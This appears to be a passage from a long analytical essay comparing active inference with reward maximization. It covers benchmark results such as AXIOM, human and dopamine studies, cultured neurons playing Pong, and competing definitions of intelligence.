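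*Reinforcement Learning Through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) moved on to problems with continuous states and actions. Its program learns how its actions change the world and scores plans by the free energy of the expected future, the alternative to expected free energy described earlier. It receives the task's reward as one more observation. Because it can observe the true state, it seeks information only about its model's parameters.

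One task was the car in the valley, this time with no guided tours and a reward only at the goal. The program reached the best possible score in its first episode. A version without the information term did not, on average, explore well enough to succeed in 25 episodes, and it stayed in the region that random actions can reach. This ablation isolates the information term, which made a large difference. But the reward-only version did not plan for what it would learn, so the result fits the earlier finding that a bonus helps planners that don't account for future learning. In another task, catching a ball in a cup, random actions were enough to find the reward, and every version reached the same level after about 20 episodes.

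Tschantz and colleagues also report that their program scored much higher than soft actor-critic, a leading model-free method, after 100 episodes of making a simulated half-cheetah run and flip. They did not run the reward-only version on these tasks, which they say do not require directed exploration. The gain probably came from learning a model, since programs that do so usually need less data than model-free ones. In a maze without rewards, their program covered more of the maze than a weak baseline, an agent that moved at random.

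### AXIOM and its ten games

The best-known recent result is in *AXIOM* (2025), by Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, who built a program of the same name at the company VERSES. The program learns simple video games from the screen image within 10,000 steps, without a neural network.

AXIOM models the screen as a set of objects. One part of the model groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types by color and shape. A third part keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that all the objects share. The last part learns when an object switches motions, based on its position, the nearest other object, the player's action and the reward. If no existing category explains a new observation well enough, the program adds one. Every 500 frames it tries merging pairs of categories, so that several events in which a ball hit the floor and the player lost a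 point can become a general rule.

To choose an action, AXIOM simulates up to 512 plans over 32 steps and gives each a score:

Σ_t γᵗ (predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain)

The agent then carries out the first action of the best plan. The game supplies the reward, and the designers set the weight of 0.1, which corresponds to a preference strength of 10. Sajid and colleagues had written that active inference needs no such parameter to balance exploration against reward, although they acknowledged that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role.

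Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning programs known for learning from little data. BBF is model-free, while DreamerV3 learns a neural network model of the world and trains on experience simulated by that model. The table shows each program's total reward after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
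|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −87 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 141 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 197 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −45 | −96 | −55 |

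AXIOM beat both rivals on six games, tied with the better one on two, and lost to both on Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as they did on every game. It won by a very large margin on Gold and Hunt. The two rivals had barely started to learn these games, and Heins and colleagues confirmed that they improve with more training, so the result shows a difference in speed of learning.

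The version without information gain is a reward maximizer that uses AXIOM's model. It scored higher than the full program on eight of the ten games, and its total was 849, compared with 712. Many of the differences are within the variation between runs, but those on Cross and Drive are too large to be explained by that variation. Heins and colleagues explain that the information-gain bonus draws the program toward states that are informative but lose points. The bonus seems to have helped on Bounce, where the full program scored 27 and the reward maximizer 8.

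Switching off the merging of categories lowered the total far more, to 371. Most of the loss came from Gold and Hunt, where what the program learns in one part of the screen has to be applied in others. So AXIOM's advantage over BBF and DreamerV3 comes from the structure of its model, which a reward maximizer can use just as well.

The games also suit AXIOM. Heins and colleagues designed them along with the program, and filled them with single-colored objects that move along smooth paths and rarely interact, which is what AXIOM assumes about the world. This is a reasonable way to test whether assumptions about objects speed up learning, and they clearly do, but we learn less from it about games where the assumptions fail. Heins and colleagues call the hand-built assumptions the main limitation, and hope that later versions will discover them from data.

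### Active inference without expected free energy

*Distributional Active Inference*, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, reports results on much harder problems. Its program controls simulated robots in 19 tasks, five of them from camera images. Training took three million frames in the camera tasks and between one and two million steps in the others. Each task supplied a reward at every step, and the paper turns the return into preferences by exponentiating it, as is usual.

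The program belongs to distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. It adds a model of how uncertain each estimate is, which it learns separately for each state and action. It picks actions with a high average return and explores by adding random noise to them.

The paper includes an ablation called DTD3, the same kind of program without the part derived from active inference. The full program had a higher average final score than DTD3 on 17 of the 19 tasks, though some margins were tiny. On one of the hardest tasks, making a simulated dog run, it scored 382, compared with 260 for DTD3 and 185 for DSAC, a leading distributional method. The full program was the best of all those tested on 12 tasks, and it needed only about 12% more computing time than DTD3.

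This is good evidence for the new component. But the paper states that the program has no explicit expected free energy objective and no separate term for information, so the component improves how a reward maximizer estimates returns. The paper's derivation also includes a term that makes the agent's actions more random. When the designers tested a version with this term, the score on the running dog task fell from 382 to 300, and they left the term out of the main program.

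A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the gain comes from compressing the state and depends on the world being compressible. An agent on a two-dimensional grid had to reach a distant rewarding state, and its position along a single hidden dimension determined what would happen next. As the distance grew, the new program kept finding the reward, while an ordinary distributional program and a model-based one failed. In a version of the task with nothing to compress, the new program did no better than the ordinary distributional one.

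According to the paper's introduction, active inference had until then brought no major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods, and earlier attempts had mostly rediscovered known ways of encouraging exploration.

### An agent that only moved down

Active inference agents that use neural networks can also fail. In *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), Champion and colleagues built a series of these agents for a task that requires moving shapes to the correct side of an image. They tried five definitions of expected free energy, but only agents that maximized reward solved the task. One agent that minimized expected free energy always chose "down". It learned to predict the result of moving down very well, but gathered too little data about the other actions to learn that they were useful.

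Champion and colleagues trace the collapse to the epistemic term, which was the only difference between this agent and a successful reward maximizer. As they describe it, the term brought together the agent's prediction of the next state and its belief after seeing the next image, whereas information gain rewards a difference between the two. The agent was therefore avoiding surprises instead of seeking information, like someone who stays in a dark room. The failure may reflect the difficulty of implementing expected free energy with neural networks more than a problem with the objective itself.

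### Staying near the food

A correctly implemented agent can also explore very little. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed agents on a 5×5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, and a meal restores 15, up to a maximum of 30. An agent that runs out of energy dies. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing at it.

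The active inference agent used sophisticated inference. It preferred all living states equally and gave death a low probability. Its rival followed the maximum occupancy principle, which tells an agent to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. In these tests only the variety of actions counted, and the value of a living state was

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(γ E[V(s′)]),

where s includes the agent's belief about the food. Death has a value of zero because a dead agent has only one thing it can do. The rival therefore looks for food without preferring it, since it needs energy to keep its options open.

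When the active inference agent nearly always took its best action, it settled at one food source and lived a long time. With more random choices, it wandered more and died sooner. The fairest comparison is at a setting where the two agents' choices were about equally random and their lifespans were similar. There, the maximum occupancy agent traveled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

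The agent prefers every square equally, but it compares only its next state with those preferences, and it can predict exactly where each move will take it. Its earlier positions don't count, so the preferences give it no reason to spread its time across the squares. Its ambiguity term also favors the food. Away from both food sources, the agent's two observations are as random as coin tosses, which gives an ambiguity of 2 ln 2 = 1.386. On a food source, one of them is certain, which halves the ambiguity for as long as the agent stays.

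Rewarding information gain directly might not have made the agent travel either. Because the food comes and goes at random, an agent that stays at one source gains 0.50 in information at every step, or 4.0 over eight steps. Walking to the other corner takes eight steps and yields at most 0.69 on arrival. The food source is like the coin that someone flips again before every pull, because both keep supplying new information, but information about the food is useful.

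Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in a world where uncertainty is spread over many things. Their result shows only that a curious agent may have little reason to travel, not that traveling is better. It also doesn't favor either active inference or reward maximization, since they did not test an ordinary reward maximizer. Their maximum occupancy agent is close to one, though. Its equation is the soft Bellman equation with λ = 1, a uniformly random default policy, and a constant reward of ln 5 = 1.61 for every step of life, because there are five actions.

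Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, also thinks the two principles are close. If active inference is read broadly enough to include keeping one's choice of plans as open as possible, the main difference he finds is that it explicitly requires the agent's observations to be probable under its model. In the grid world, this requirement steers the agent away from death, which is improbable under its model, while the maximum occupancy agent avoids death because a dead agent has no choices.

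### The cost of planning

Planning takes a lot of computing time in most of these programs. AXIOM takes 18 milliseconds to update its model after each step and 252 to 534 milliseconds to plan the next one, depending on how many plans it simulates. BBF does no planning and takes 135 milliseconds to update. DreamerV3 is slower than both, at more than a second per step, partly because it has 420 million parameters, while AXIOM has at most 1.6 million.

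Sophisticated inference normally searches a tree of possible futures that grows exponentially with depth. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote avoided this by working out the best action in advance for every combination of position, energy and belief. They rounded beliefs to the nearest tenth, which still leaves 25 × 31 × 11 × 11 = 93,775 combinations on a grid of 25 squares. A third food source would multiply this by 11. Most reinforcement learning programs avoid such calculations by having a neural network estimate values from experience. *Distributional Active Inference* does the same, which is why it could handle a running dog.

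### The gap in scale

All these programs are tiny compared with the leading AI systems of late 2026. Developers first train a very large neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a person or a program can score the result. The resulting systems can write software and prove theorems, while AXIOM plays games that people can learn in minutes.

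The first stage minimizes surprisal, as a supporter of active inference could point out, because the network learns by lowering the average surprisal of the next piece of text. This is ordinary statistical model fitting, which was developed without the free energy principle, and reward maximizers can learn their models in the same way. In the second stage, developers often penalize the network for departing too far from what it learned in the first, and this penalty makes the stage a form of KL control. The standard recipe lacks the term that would distinguish active inference, which is expected information gain about hidden states.

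The performance gap is strong evidence that engineers can build very capable systems without expected free energy. Anyone who claims that machines need it to plan or solve unfamiliar problems now has to explain how these systems do so without it. The gap is much weaker evidence about which theory is right. Companies have spent far more money and computing power on prediction and reinforcement learning than anyone has spent on active inference, so active inference could be behind for lack of investment. The gap is also weak evidence about brains, which may work on principles that are hard to run on present-day chips.

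Success at this scale cannot refute active inference either, because its supporters can use the theorems on strong preferences to describe whatever reinforcement learning achieves as a limiting case of active inference. By the same theorems, they cannot count AXIOM's wins as evidence against reward maximization. Comparing the two objectives would require training two equally large systems on the same data and rewards, with an information term in only one of them, on tasks where the best plan depends on finding something out.

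## What do people, brains and cultured neurons do?

To compare the theories in people, psychologists write each one as a model with adjustable parameters, such as a learning rate, and find the values that make a person's actual choices most probable. The better theory should give those choices a higher probability. Psychologists use this method because they can't switch off the information term in a person and see what changes, as designers can in a program.

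A model with enough parameters can fit almost anything, so researchers penalize complexity. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, use two common scores:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of trials, and L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to all of a person's choices. Lower scores are better. In an invented example with 120 trials, the two scores pick different winners:

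| Parameters | Probability given to each actual choice | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 95.6 | 109.5 |
| 2 | 68% | 96.6 | 102.1 |

Each parameter adds 2 to AIC and 4.8 to BIC, so the more complex model has the better score only on AIC. Both scores rank only the models that researchers tested, so a model can score best because the alternative was poor.

### Two kinds of exploration

*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes curiosity about the current hidden state, such as whether there is milk in the tea, from curiosity about an unknown parameter of the agent's model, such as what milky tea tastes like. The agent learns the state by looking for observations whose meaning it already knows, and learns a parameter by trying options whose outcomes it has rarely seen.

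These results come from simulations, not from people or animals. In one, a simulated rat made 32 choices between the arms of a T-shaped maze. The left arm always had a small reward, with a utility of 2. The right arm had either a large reward, with a utility of 4, or nothing, with a utility of −2, and the rat didn't know the odds. When the right arm had the large reward half the time, the rat mostly chose that arm for about ten trials and then switched to the left. When it had the large reward 75% of the time, the rat stayed with the right arm. A rat that lacked the term for learning about parameters and chose with very little randomness never found out that the right arm was better.

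Schwartenbeck and colleagues also suggest looking in real behavior for a strong early preference for the unfamiliar arm that fades as the rat learns. Curiosity about parameters causes this pattern, whereas random exploration causes no early peak.

This is a good way to distinguish curiosity from randomness, but it can't distinguish active inference from reward maximization. A Bayes-optimal reward maximizer with the same starting beliefs would also try the right arm first. Doing so lowers its expected reward on that trial by 1, but half the time it wins and can then expect 3 from the right arm, instead of 2 from the left, on each of the other 31 trials.

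### Fitting people's choices

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people a similar problem while recording electrical activity from their scalps. Each person collected apples over 120 trials, and the apples determined their pay. A safe path always gave 6 apples, while a risky path gave an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random from trial to trial. On some trials, people could give a ranger one apple to learn the context, and they usually did.

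The active inference model had a better BIC than a model-free and a model-based reward learner, although Zhang and colleagues show the margins only in a graph. It had five parameters, including separate weights for reward, for information about the context, and for information about the paths' rewards. The reward learners had two and three parameters, and Zhang and colleagues describe no exploration bonus in either.

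The winning model was in effect a reward learner with two adjustable information bonuses. Zhang and colleagues write that active inference provides "a superior exploration bonus". Their result is some evidence that people seek information, but it does not show that people weigh information against reward in the way expected free energy specifies, because the weights were free to vary when the model was fitted.

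Paying the ranger is not strong evidence for a bonus either, because a reward maximizer who knows the odds will pay every time. Someone who knows the context can take the risky path when it is good and the safe path otherwise, which averages 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying. Without the ranger's help, both paths average 6. People also occasionally took the risky path in the bad context even late in the experiment, which is a better sign of curiosity. The fitted model did not reproduce this, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people had forgotten the payoffs and wanted to recheck them.

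In the brain recordings, expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole when people decided whether to ask, and in the middle frontal gyrus when they chose a path. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that Zhang and colleagues had made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings. They added a correction, and some of the identified regions changed, but another reviewer still advised caution about the locations.

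The middle frontal result may also reflect reward alone, since reward is part of expected free energy and correlated with activity in the same region. Ma (2026), in *High-frequency broadband activity in a distributed set of regions encodes subjective value*, recorded brain activity from inside the skull while people made risky choices. The recordings showed sustained signals of subjective value in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which includes much of the middle frontal gyrus.

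Gijsen and colleagues reanalyzed four existing datasets from the two-step task. A person first picks one of two options. Each option leads to its usual second stage 70% of the time and to the other one 30%. The person then picks again and either gets a reward or doesn't, with odds that drift over time. In one of the four studies, the outcome was instead an electric shock or no shock. They compared active inference with the standard model for this task, a mixture of model-free and model-based reinforcement learning with no exploration bonus.

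| Data set | People | Estimated share that active inference describes better, by AIC | By BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 86% | 82% |
| Spaceship | 21 | 89% | 87% |
| Online | 197 | 43% | 68% |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 50% and 41% | 66% and 65% |

Active inference won clearly in the two smallest data sets, where the experimenters had taken special care to explain the task. In the other two, the winner depends on which score is used.

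Curiosity probably explains only part of active inference's advantage. The active inference model kept a full probability distribution for each option and gave old evidence less weight over time, while the rival model kept a single estimated value. In the Magic Carpet and Spaceship data, active inference had the largest advantage for people who made the most use of the task's structure (correlations of 0.71 and 0.63). The advantage was less closely related to preference strength (correlations of −0.35 and −0.45).

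About half of the participants had a fitted preference strength low enough for information to affect their choices. Many of the others had values near the top of the allowed range, where the model is almost a pure reward maximizer. When Gijsen and colleagues simulated the participants with low values, the simulations still explored less than the real people had.

A fairer test would give both models the same learning rule and add an exploration bonus to the reward learner. In bandit tasks, people choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The cognitive scientist Angela Yu describes their choices as showing an "uncertainty bonus" on top of estimated reward. She expects the size of this bonus to depend on which learning model one assumes. Gijsen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty.

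Models can also improve on a simple reward learner fairly easily without using active inference. In one experiment in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026), 95 people played a bandit game in which the options' chances of reward always added up to one. A foraging model, which compares the current option with a threshold, like an animal deciding whether to leave a feeding site, fit better than a traditional reward learner, with an AIC of 14,116.5 against 14,746. The difference of 630 accumulated over 28,200 trials, so the models differed little on each one. The foraging model gave a typical choice a probability of 78.6%, and the traditional model gave it 77.5%.

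The best evidence for an information bonus comes from experiments that separate information from reward. Gijsen and colleagues cite one by Horvath and colleagues, who withheld the outcome on some trials, so that people could earn a reward without learning anything from it. People's choices were sensitive to expected information gain. This is hard to explain with a simple reward learner, but a reward maximizer that plans ahead might explain it.

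### What does dopamine signal?

The two theories also give different accounts of dopamine. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his collaborators recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal and no longer at the juice, and their firing dipped if the juice failed to arrive. This closely matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error:

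δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The prediction error is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. A positive error means things turned out better than the agent predicted, and the agent uses the error to correct its value estimates.

FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015), in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, point to findings that are hard to reconcile. Activating dopamine cells with light can replace an actual reward in learning. But a large body of evidence suggests that dopamine isn't necessary for learning, and that depleting it mainly harms performance.

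They return to Friston's idea that dopamine signals precision. Here this means the precision of an agent's beliefs about its possible actions, which is roughly its confidence in its plans. An active inference agent can multiply expected free energy by this confidence before it chooses. At the two feeding sites, an agent with a confidence of 1 chooses the better site 73% of the time, as before. With a confidence of 3 it does so 95% of the time, and with a confidence of 0.2 only 55%. The least confident agent knows just as well which site is better, but this has little effect on its choice. In simulations by FitzGerald and colleagues, depleting dopamine similarly impaired performance but not learning, while exciting the dopamine cells drove reward learning.

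The confidence account also gives value some role in behavior. *The anatomy of choice*, which defends the account, discusses experiments in which stimulating certain cells during a choice effectively adds to or subtracts from an action's value. Friston and his collaborators had earlier asserted that the value of a state is a consequence of behavior and not its cause, but in this paper they accept that the value of an action is both.

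Human studies support the confidence account but don't rule out the reward account. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports that activity in a dopamine-rich part of the brain followed people's expected certainty as they decided whether to accept an offer or wait for a higher one. But someone who becomes more certain of getting the higher offer also expects more reward. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (2020) applied both an active inference model and a simple reward learner to people's choices, and linked the variability of those choices to the availability of dopamine receptors. Both theories have a parameter for this variability, so the link could fit either.

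The two accounts often make the same predictions because an unexpected reward can raise an agent's confidence in what it is doing, and a disappointment can lower it. *The phantastic organ* (2026) makes this point and suggests a way to tell the accounts apart. If dopamine signals confidence, dopamine cells should also respond to information that isn't rewarding but helps the agent choose.

This test has to be designed carefully, because useful information can also change how much reward the agent expects. The ranger's answer in the apple game would work well. After paying, a person waiting for the answer expects 7.8 apples. Hearing that the context is good raises this to 9.6, and hearing that it is bad lowers it to 6, so the reward prediction error is +1.8 or −1.8. In both cases, the person learns which path to take, and the better path is expected to yield 3.6 more apples than the other.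 If dopamine signals confidence about which plan is best, it should rise after both answers, but if it signals reward prediction error, it should fall after the bad news. A defender of the confidence account could reply that "confidence" means confidence in getting a good outcome, but then the two accounts would be hard to tell apart.

### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) tried to teach neurons a task without using anything they would call a reward. In the earlier experiments they build on, cultured neurons had learned to separate mixed signals into their sources but could not affect the signals they received. Kagan and colleagues grew a layer of mouse or human neurons on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity, and connected it to a simplified version of the video game Pong. They call the system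 DishBrain. Eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position through the location and rate of stimulation, and the cells' activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same predictable stimulation, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to make their inputs more predictable, they should learn to hit the ball.

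Kagan and colleagues ran 160 control sessions and 239 sessions in which cultures played the game. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulation that moved the paddle at random. Only the playing cultures made significantly more hits per rally in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first 5, with t = 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. If these tests compare early and late play within each session, the average improvements were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which are fairly large effects.

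The human cells played worse at first than the chips without cells and the random simulation, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. By the end, both kinds of culture had longer rallies on average than every control group. The 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, so they are not independent tests. The cultures also seemed to relearn the game in each session, with no robust improvement from day to day.

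The word "sentience" in the title caused a dispute. Kagan and colleagues define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require feelings. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists published a response rejecting the claims of intelligence and sentience, and Kagan and colleagues defended their terminology in a reply. Why the cells improved matters more for reward maximization than this dispute does.

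### Is unpredictable stimulation a punishment?

Psychologists usually call an event a punishment if it makes the behavior that came before it less frequent. By that definition, the random stimulation was a punishment if the cells learned to avoid it. If one assigned it a reward of −1, a reward maximizer would also learn to hit the ball.

Active inference adds that the neurons avoid the stimulation because it is unpredictable. Testing this would require changing only how predictable the stimulation is. But in the main experiment, the stimulation after a miss was also slower than after a hit and lasted 40 times as long.

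Kagan and colleagues ran 486 more sessions to compare three feedback conditions. Some cultures received the original stimulation. Others received silence after a miss, followed by a restart in a random direction. The rest received no feedback, and after a miss the ball bounced and play continued. Only the first group improved significantly over time, but the cultures that received silence did better in the last 15 minutes than those that received no feedback.

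Kagan and colleagues attribute this to the random restart, which makes a miss less predictable than a hit even without the random stimulation. That is possible, but the silence itself was very predictable, much like a dark room. They also used the entropy of the cells' activity as a proxy for surprise. Entropy rose after random stimulation, as they had predicted, but it was even higher after silence, which produced less learning than random stimulation did. They respond that entropy inside the culture need not match the entropy of its input, and they call their results supportive but "not conclusive".

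They also describe a mechanism that requires neither surprise nor reward. The rapid stimulation after a hit could stabilize the connections between cells, and the random stimulation after a miss could disrupt them. The cultures would then tend to keep the patterns of activity that had led to hits.

A further experiment could distinguish between these explanations. After a miss, some cultures would receive a new random pattern each time, and others would receive a fixed pattern. Both patterns would have the same number of pulses, at the same strength. A third group would receive the random pattern after a hit and the fixed one after a miss. If cells avoid unpredictability, the third group should learn to miss the ball. If they avoid any long stimulation, the first two groups should learn to hit it equally well.

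Even if the third group did learn to miss, this would not refute reward maximization, because an agent whose reward is the negative surprisal of its inputs would also learn to miss.

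## Which theory gives the better definition of goal-directed intelligence?

The cultured neurons got better at Pong, but whether that makes them intelligent depends on what the word means. A useful definition should count people and crows as intelligent and exclude stones. It should also allow degrees and rank clear cases correctly, placing a person above a crow and a program that can learn many games above one that can only play tic-tac-toe. A definition of goal-directed intelligence must also specify where the goals come from, or nobody can check whether a system reaches them.

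### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give the best-known definition based on reward. They reviewed definitions by psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into one, which describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The agent has to know what the goal is. Explaining it in words would rule out dogs and cats, and building it in would limit each agent to a single goal. Legg and Hutter therefore use a reward signal, much as animal trainers use treats. The agent always tries to collect reward, but what earns reward differs between environments. Their formula is

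Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The universal intelligence Υ(π) of an agent π is a weighted sum of V(π, μ), the total reward the agent can expect in each environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations. They point out that IQ tests rely on this principle. Test-takers are expected to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

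This example calculation uses three environments instead of infinitely many, and its program lengths and rewards are invented. The first environment rewards the agent for repeating one action and takes 3 bits to describe. The second rewards it for alternating between two actions and takes 5 bits. The third is chess, which takes 20 bits.

| Agent | Repeating (weight 0.125) | Alternating (weight 0.031) | Chess (weight 0.000001) | Υ |
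|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Learner without memory | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.128 |
| Learner that remembers its last action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.141 |

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence ranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a very simple program that can learn a little about almost anything. Planning ahead also raises an agent's score. In one of their environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small immediate reward, or climb for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. An agent that always rests collects a total reward of 1/16, while one that keeps climbing collects 1/3.

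The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI follows the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior that gives each environment a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

The measure handles degrees of intelligence and clear cases well. It gives even a stone a score, because a stone that always "does nothing" gets some reward by luck, but that score should be very low.

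Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as computable only asymptotically, meaning that more computation can bring the estimate ever closer to the true value. This is a serious problem for a test, but less so for a definition. Legg and Hutter note that mathematicians also define randomness in a way that nobody can fully test.

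The choice of weights is harder to defend. Program length depends on the programming language. In a language that had chess built in as a 1-bit command and needed one extra bit for everything else, the chess specialist would score 0.5 and the learner with memory would score only 0.07. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change the ranking. They suggest allowing only simple languages, but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

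The measure also has the reward come from the environment, which is odd because the pain of touching something hot comes from a person's own body. Sajid and colleagues count this in favor of active inference, where an outcome's value depends on the creature that observes it. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate picture would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent. They do not want to give the agent control of the reward, because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

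Υ therefore measures how well an agent pursues goals that someone else sets. A highly intelligent agent that ignored the reward signal and pursued its own goals could score as badly as one that acts at random.

### Intelligence as self-evidencing

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) defines intelligence as "the capacity to accumulate evidence for a generative model of one's sensed world." Accumulating evidence here means keeping surprisal low. Friston and colleagues call this self-evidencing and base it on the argument from persistence.

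In active inference, an agent's goals are represented as preferences, which are part of its model and define what kind of thing it is. Some preferences are precise, such as not being eaten, and others are loose, such as liking coffee in the morning but not minding tea. On this view, a Bayesian reward maximizer is a special case that has a very precise preference for reward and hardly any preferences about other outcomes. It is more natural to locate the hermit's goals in the hermit's preferences than in the environment.

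The active inference definition is much worse at excluding things that are not intelligent. Friston and colleagues say that their account applies at every scale "from rocks to rockstars". They grant that rocks are not agents as such, but say that the inside of a rock in some sense "knows" that its surroundings are well below its melting point. If intelligence were only success at persisting, a granite boulder would be more intelligent than any person, because it lasts longer. They would presumably answer that a person represents far more of the world than a boulder does. That is true, but then the richness of their models distinguishes intelligent things from the rest, and the definition has no scale for measuring that richness.

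Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, draw sharper lines by distinguishing three kinds of behavior:

- Reactive behavior responds to the present without predicting what an action will lead to. A thermostat does this.
- Sentient behavior comes from comparing plans by the observations they are expected to produce. Insects might do this, and so might the cultured neurons. The word does not imply feelings here.
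- Intentional behavior also aims at a particular hidden state, possibly many steps away. Mammals might do this.

A sentient agent in this sense picks plans by the usual rule, with probability proportional to exp(−G). An intentional agent uses exp(−G − H) instead, where H penalizes moves that do not bring the intended state closer. To calculate H, the agent works backward from the goal to find how many steps away each state is. If it is six steps away, it penalizes any move to a state that is not five steps away. Given two otherwise equal moves, one toward the goal and one into a dead end, an agent with a penalty of 5 would choose the dead end 0.7% of the time. In the simulations, an agent without an intended state failed at a harder version of Pong, and adding one restored its performance.

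This classification puts the thermostat where most people would. But Friston, Salvatori and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behavior. That is true only if reinforcement learning means programs that do not plan. Working backward from a goal is backward induction, a standard method for maximizing reward, and they trace it to dynamic programming themselves. A reward maximizer that plans in a POMDP also compares the observations its actions might produce.

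The classification also depends on how a program arrives at its actions. The agent that stayed near the food updated its beliefs as it went, but it took its actions from a table its designers had worked out in advance. Friston and colleagues give choosing actions from a lookup table as an example of reactive behavior. If the same agent had calculated each action on the spot, its behavior would have counted as sentient, although an observer could not have told the difference.

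The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and he argued that it would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how a machine works if it can solve a huge range of problems. A measure of performance can still capture much of what makes planning seem more intelligent than looking things up, because tests in many environments would reveal the difference. Suppose one agent finds food by following a table of instructions and another does so by planning. If somebody moved the food, the first would keep following its old instructions, while the second could make a new plan once it learned of the change.

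The 2022 paper also orders AI systems by mechanism, in stages from zero to four. Stage zero includes deep learning and Bayesian reinforcement learning. Stage two, "sophisticated intelligence", covers agents that plan by predicting what they would believe after each action. Friston and colleagues say this stage corresponds to what people call artificial general intelligence. The program that used sophisticated inference to find its way around a maze of five positions fits this description. The leading AI systems of late 2026 can do vastly more, but developers build them with stage-zero methods. If the stages are meant to rank intelligence, they wrongly place the maze program above these far more capable systems. The stages could instead be read as describing kinds of processing, but then they do not show which system is more intelligent.

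In their 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues also treat curiosity as part of intelligence, calling the choice of observations that reduce uncertainty a hallmark of natural intelligence. Their argument that a program cannot learn to be curious fails for programs with memory, some of which have learned to explore from reward alone. Curiosity is also a poor requirement for intelligence in general, because an agent that already knew everything relevant to its goals would have no use for curiosity and would be no less intelligent without it.

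### Could either theory be false?

Critics often complain that the free energy principle cannot be false. The philosophers Mel Andrews, Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright have examined what kind of claim it makes. Friston agrees that no experiment could refute the principle. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics and looks to specific models for testable predictions.

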